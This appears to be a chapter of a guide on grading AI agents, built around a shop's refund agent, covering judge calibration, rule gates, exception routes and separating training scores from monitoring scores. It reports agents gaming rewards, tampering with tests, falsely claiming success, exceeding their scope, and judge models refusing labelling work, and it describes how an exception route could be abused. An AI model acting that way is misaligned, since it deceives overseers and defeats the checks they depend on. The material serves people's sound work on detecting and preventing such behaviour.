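The catch rate and the false-alarm rate should appear separately. Overall agreement with human labels is misleading when bad runs are rare, because a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 98% of sessions if 2% are bad. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is

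κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On one kind of task in *BAITBENCH*, the two judges agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52, because they would have agreed on about 72% of runs by chance, given how often each judge gave each verdict. The judges had applied different thresholds for what counted as noise in the results.

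Each call to the judge should contain one question. Anthropic advises grading each dimension of a task with a separate judge and a clear rubric. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, uses a single question to cover tampering with tests, sandbagging, flattering evaluators and several other problems. The judge gives its reasoning first and then the probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want the transcript flagged. Such a broad question is convenient for a first pass, but a reviewer can't tell from a high score what to look for, and the shop couldn't tell which part of the definition was causing false alarms. A narrower question, such as "Did the agent say it had issued a refund that isn't in the log?", is easier for a model to answer and for a person to check.

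The judge also needs the option to answer "unknown". Anthropic recommends this to stop a judge from inventing an answer when the trace doesn't contain enough information. *Occamy-1.0* describes a similar rule. Its developers confirm reward hacking only if they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and they leave cases with missing evidence for people to review.

Unknown verdicts can change the result a lot, so the shop has to report them. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the detector flagged 25.8% of all Gemini runs for reaching an answer without doing the work. The rate rises to 36.2% if runs without a verdict are left out, and to 54.6% if they are all counted as bad. These runs probably weren't a random selection, so 36.2% isn't a reliable middle estimate, and the result should be given as a range from 25.8% to 54.6%.

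Finally, the shop should repeat the comparison with human labels whenever it changes the judge's model, even if the prompt stays the same. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models used one prompt to look for improper shortcuts in the same 300 solutions to science problems. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. If a company had switched from Claude to GPT-5.2, its reported rate of shortcuts would have almost doubled with no change in the work. Some of the false alarms were honest mistakes that the judge had taken for fabrication, and two came from problems that had no valid solution.

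A new judge model may also refuse to label transcripts. Hall and Thompson wanted to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused when given METR's original prompt.

Changing the agent also calls for a recheck, because a new agent may fail in ways the old labelled set doesn't contain. The shop can keep the set current by adding the sessions people read each month, both flagged and randomly sampled. It should record how each session was chosen, since only the random sample shows how common a fault is.

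## Combining process and outcome measures in one scheme

By now the online shop might have an outcome check on its database, half a dozen rule checks and an LLM judge calibrated against human reviewers. Every refund run then gets several scores. The shop can combine them in a weighted sum, let a failed rule check cancel the other scores (a gate), or keep them separate. This choice can change which agent the shop deploys.

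### One thousand refund requests

Suppose the shop tries two agents on the same 1,000 requests. Agent A resolves more than Agent B but often breaks a binding rule, for example by paying before it checks who is asking.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 800 | 700 |
| Resolved, but broke a rule | 240 | 35 |
| Resolved without breaking a rule | 560 | 665 |

On outcomes alone, A is ahead by 100 requests. If a broken rule sets a run's score to zero, B is ahead by 105.

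With a weighted sum, the result depends on the weights. Suppose each resolved request adds one point and each rule breach subtracts p points. A then scores 800 − 240p and B scores 700 − 35p, so B wins only if p is above 100/205, or about 0.49. At a penalty of 0.3, A wins by 728 to 689.5 because its 100 extra resolutions outweigh its 205 extra breaches, a trade-off the shop may never have meant to allow.

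A gate is equivalent to a penalty of 1, so a breach counts the same as an unresolved request. That can be too lenient, since giving a thief a refund is worse than giving no refund. At a penalty of 3, A would score 80 and B 595. Under a gate, an agent that can't resolve a request within the rules also has no reason to follow them, because it scores zero either way.

Counting rule violations can also change which agent is cheaper per request. *AutoOntologyBench* divides the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes without a violation. If each run costs the shop $0.10, A is cheaper per resolved request (12.5 cents against 14.3), but B is cheaper per request resolved without a violation (15 cents against 17.9).

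A gated score leaves out information the shop needs. An agent that resolved 560 requests and broke no rules would tie with A, which broke the rules with 240 customers. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a test of agents that use websites, therefore reports the completion rate, the rate of completion without violations, and the frequency of each kind of violation. The breakdown also shows what to fix. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 73.5% of the failures on tasks with forbidden actions involved no forbidden action. The agents had left another part of the job undone, so stricter rules wouldn't have helped.

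However, separate scores aren't enough to decide which agent to deploy. The shop can rank agents by the gated score and use the separate scores to understand the ranking.

### Easy points and serious mistakes

A weighted sum is more dangerous in training, because the model can learn which points are easiest to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) demonstrates this with medical advice. The researchers trained a small model to maximize a weighted sum of criteria, each checked by an LLM judge. They also scored its answers on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells the patient to seek emergency care.

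Training raised the kind of score it rewarded from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they only reworded an answer.

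To test whether the addition caused the loss, the researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Their full method also gives each group a condition that cancels it, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well below the untrained model's 54.1, so a better way of combining criteria reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. An LLM judge applied the physicians' criteria, and the model wrote single answers instead of doing long tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

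Raising the weight on the important criterion may not be enough. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, finds that when one goal is much easier than another, the model often optimizes for the easy one regardless of the weights. The paper reports better results from giving the easy reward only after the hard one had passed a threshold.

### What gates cost

Suppose the shop requires every run to pass six checks, and each check wrongly fails 5% of clean runs. If the errors are independent, a clean run passes all six about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so about 26% of clean runs are rejected. An agent that never broke a rule would pass four runs in a row 29% of the time. To keep the share of clean runs rejected at 5%, each check could wrongly fail no more than about 0.85% of them. Real errors often overlap, which lowers the share rejected. If all six checks wrongly failed the same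 runs, it would be 5%.

A judge whose flags are nearly all correct can still reject a substantial share of an agent's clean work. When Cao and colleagues checked their judge by hand, 3 of the 63 flags on Mistral's successful airline runs were wrong. But only about 18 of Mistral's successes passed all six checks. If those 18 were clean, the judge wrongly rejected 3 of about 21 clean runs, or one in seven. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 2 of about 90. These counts are too small for precise rates, but they show why the shop should measure wrong flags as a share of clean runs as well as a share of all flags.

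Errors in the gate also change the refund comparison. Suppose the whole gate wrongly fails 5% of clean runs and misses 10% of breaches:

- **Agent A:** 560 × 0.95 + 240 × 0.10 = 556
- **Agent B:** 665 × 0.95 + 35 × 0.10 ≈ 635

B still wins, but its lead shrinks from 105 to 79. A's score is close to the true 560 only because 24 missed breaches nearly offset 28 wrongly failed runs. The ranking is fairly robust if the judge has the same error rates for both agents, since it would have to miss almost half of all breaches before A would win. The ranking is less robust if the judge wrongly fails one agent's runs more often, for example because that agent works in an unusual order. If the judge wrongly failed more than about 17% of B's clean runs but only 5% of A's, A would win.

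In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a low-effort way to find rules that are too strict. Their software turns a written policy into code that blocks forbidden tool calls. Before using the code, they replay it over recorded runs in which an agent succeeded without it. One draft rule for a telecom company would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. An airline rule on customer consent would have refused 5 of 6 bookings, mainly because agents made two changes after a single "yes" and the rule required a separate "yes" for each. The policy's owner has to decide whether one "yes" is enough. A successful run can still breach the policy, so a refusal in the replay is a reason to read the run, not proof that the rule is wrong.

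A gate that acts during the run wastes less good work than one that scores the run afterwards, because an agent whose booking is blocked can ask for consent and try again. On airline tasks, Yu and colleagues measured a single-trial success rate of 47.6% with the gate and 39.2% without it. That difference could be chance, but the gains in passing two, three or four trials in a row were statistically significant. Success on retail tasks didn't change significantly.

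The shop can also make fewer of its checks mandatory. Anthropic lists combining weighted scores with required checks among the normal ways to grade an agent. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the score is zero if one essential criterion fails or two are only partly met. Otherwise, the remaining criteria refine the score. *CARE* (2026) gives a veto only to criteria written to block known ways of gaming the reward. In *RUBAS* (2026), breaking a strict rule lowers the score only for the part of the job that the rule covers. This softer penalty would suit the shop's rules on tone, but a refund without an identity check should set the whole score to zero.

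### A route for exceptions

Some departures from a rule are justified. The shop's identity service might be down when a customer urgently needs to change an address, or a rule might forbid something that the policy's author would have allowed. Doctors can record why a quality measure shouldn't apply to a patient, and the shop can offer its agents something similar:

1. The shop marks the rules that allow exceptions. The identity check before a refund and the $100 limit don't.
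2. Before departing from a rule, the agent records which rule it is, the reason, and the log entry that supports the reason.
3. A program checks that the log entry exists and matches the claim.
4. People read a random sample of the reasons and accept or reject each one.

Suppose Agent A recorded a reason in 100 of its 240 rule-breaking runs. Reviewers read 40 of these reasons and accept 10, which suggests that about 25 of the 100 runs were justified and raises A's clean total to about 585. Even if all 100 were justified, A would have 660, still fewer than B's 665, so the shop could choose B without auditing more runs.

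The program in step 3 is necessary because agents misread the evidence they check. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) tested agents on requests that a service had to fulfil by a deadline. The service failed to do so in 23 of 56 trials, and in 21 of those the agent accepted the request as fulfilled. In 20 of the 21, the agent had checked the system's state at least once before reporting success. Some agents relied on a message that the job had been submitted, and others saw the change arrive after the deadline.

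An agent could use the exception route to excuse almost anything. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent in the Hugging Face incident. The agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". As far as anyone can tell, the agent was sincere, but a reviewer should still reject its reason. An agent could also create the conditions for an exception, for example by asking for an email address the customer no longer uses and then recording that the normal check was impossible. Or it could file more exceptions than people have time to read.

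Occasional audits may not deter this if the score affects training. Suppose reviewers read a fraction *a* of exceptions and the rest get full credit. An agent then gains on average by giving a false reason, unless the penalty for getting caught is more than (1 − *a*)/*a* times the credit. With 10% audited, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the credit. It is safer to give a training reward for an exception only after a person has accepted it. In reports, the shop should assume that unread exceptions would be accepted at the same rate as those in the random sample. Leaving them out would let an agent remove difficult customers from its record, much as surgeons did by turning away very ill patients.

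Accepted exceptions can also reveal faulty rules. Yu and colleagues compared their airline code with rules written by hand. Both forbade some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allowed, so comparing them couldn't reveal the mistake. If reviewers keep accepting the same exception, the shop should change the rule.

### Scores for training and scores for watching

The shop should train on a score only if it has another measure of the same thing that it never trains on. It could train on database checks, visible software tests and rules that a program can verify. It would then reserve held-out tests, human audits, customer complaints and the judge's verdicts on whether reports are honest for monitoring. It should also monitor the agent's visible reasoning without training on it, since training can make that reasoning less informative.

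In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu trained a small model to prefer its own successful, rule-abiding runs to runs that contained a forbidden call. On new tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. But the same code defined a violation in training and in the test, so this figure alone can't show whether the model learned the policy or only how to pass the code's checks. The tasks also contained instructions planted by an attacker. These attacks succeeded in 12.4% of runs before training and 0.5% afterwards, which is better evidence because training didn't use this measure.

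Average task success didn't fall either, despite a serious failure on one kind of task. In the training run that Yu broke down by type of task, success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as making a booking, dropped from 64.3% to zero, but gains on office tasks made up for this in the average. The agent had stopped completing these travel tasks even though every run it had learned to prefer was a success. The test had only six travel tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the shop should look at results for each kind of request as well as the average.

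Yu also kept the live check in place after training. It intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2% before training.

Once a shop trains an agent on a score it has been monitoring, it can no longer use that score to tell improvement from gaming. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the rewarded score rose by 5.5 points, but physicians' criteria held out of the reward showed that the answers had become worse. Adding those criteria to the reward might have improved the answers, but the researchers would then have needed new criteria to check. Repeatedly using a monitored score to choose between versions of an agent also makes the score less reliable, though more slowly. The shop should therefore have a replacement ready before it trains on a score it has been monitoring.

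There are also reasons to train on only a few scores. Acemoglu argues for simpler metrics that are harder to game, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each part added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit. But in Baker's model, a worker neglects whatever the metric leaves out. Training on a few scores and monitoring many is a compromise, since the monitored scores can reveal neglect without becoming targets.

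If the shop does train on several scores, it can make the minor ones depend on the result. Verma first rewarded his search agent with a weighted sum of five parts. One was for the answer, and the others were for habits such as using the retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. The reward held at about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. He then changed the formula to

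reward = F + F × σ(F) × (the other four parts)

where F is the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The multiplier on the other parts is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so good habits earn nothing unless the answer is at least partly right.

This gate is the reverse of Cao and colleagues', in which a broken rule cancels a good result. The shop could use both, so that a skipped identity check cancels the whole score and efficiency earns points only if the refund is correct. Penalties for dangerous actions have to stay outside Verma's multiplier, because otherwise they would disappear whenever the agent failed its task. Verma also warns that his gate leaves a model with nothing to learn from if it almost never gets an answer right. In that case, he recommends starting with worked examples or partial credit.

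### Four kinds of work

The table gives a starting scheme for each kind of work. The review rates are judgments, not research findings, and a principal should raise them after any change to the agent or its graders.

| Work | Main measure | Gates | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Held-out tests | The agent didn't alter the tests or read hidden answers; nothing that worked before is broken | 1 in 10 passing changes, by someone who would have to maintain the code |
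| Customer support | Database and payment records, plus follow-up with customers who went silent | Identity check; refund limit; no false statements about money or policy | Every flagged session and 300 random ones a month |
| Open-ended research | Expert ratings of how well sources support the claims, whether key facts are missing, and how reliable the sources are | No invented sources or data; no claims of analyses the agent didn't run | 1 in 5 reports, and every report behind a major decision |
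| Irreversible actions | Whether each action matched an approved request | Permission limits and approval, enforced before the action | Every action, before it happens |

Research needs more review than code because it is measured mainly by judgment. Anthropic notes that experts can disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and advises frequently comparing LLM judges' assessments of research with those of human experts.

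Requiring approval for irreversible actions works only if people read what they approve. Someone who has to approve 200 deletions a day will probably stop looking closely. The principal can reduce the number of approvals by letting the agent archive files freely and requiring approval only to empty the archive.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

The clearest warning is a process score that rises while the outcome score falls. This happened to the film-editing agent that Zhao and colleagues trained with a fixed weight on its process score. The shop should stop training, go back to the last version before the two scores diverged, and see which part of the reward was still rising. It can then remove that part, fade out its weight during training, or grant it only for correct results. It should also be wary of the first convenient explanation. Verma suspected that his agent's answers were getting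 cut off, but the collapse came back after he doubled the length limit. If the shop is monitoring the agent but not training it, the pattern may instead mean that requests have become harder. The shop can test this by running the old and new versions of the agent on the same requests.

A widening gap between scores on visible and held-out tests suggests that the agent is learning to pass the visible ones without getting better at the work. The shop should first check that the gap isn't noise. One version of Verma's agent scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from a quiz dataset and 55.6% on 500, with margins of error of about 16 and 4 points. If the gap is real, someone should read the runs that pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones. If the held-out tests require something that isn't in the instructions, the tests need correcting. Otherwise, the shop should write new visible tests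 for whatever the agent gets wrong and stop choosing versions by their visible score. Giving the agent the held-out tests would close the gap without showing that its work had improved.

A sudden rise in recorded exceptions to a rule can mean that the rule no longer fits the work or that the agent has found an excuse that reviewers accept. Reading a larger sample of those exceptions should show which. Until then, the shop can stop giving credit for new ones.

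Near-perfect scores are a bad sign if complaints are rising. Anthropic points out that a test on which an agent scores 100% can still catch a decline but can't measure improvement. If complaints rise and the score doesn't move, the test may be missing a decline too. The shop should match each complaint to its run and read the runs that got full marks. If the judge missed a breach of an existing rule, the judge needs recalibrating, and if no rule covers the problem, the shop needs a new check. Some complaints will be about late deliveries or other things the agent doesn't control, and small numbers vary by chance. A rise from 20 complaints to 35 would happen by chance in roughly one comparison in twenty. While it investigates, the shop can have people approve the kind of request that customers are complaining about.
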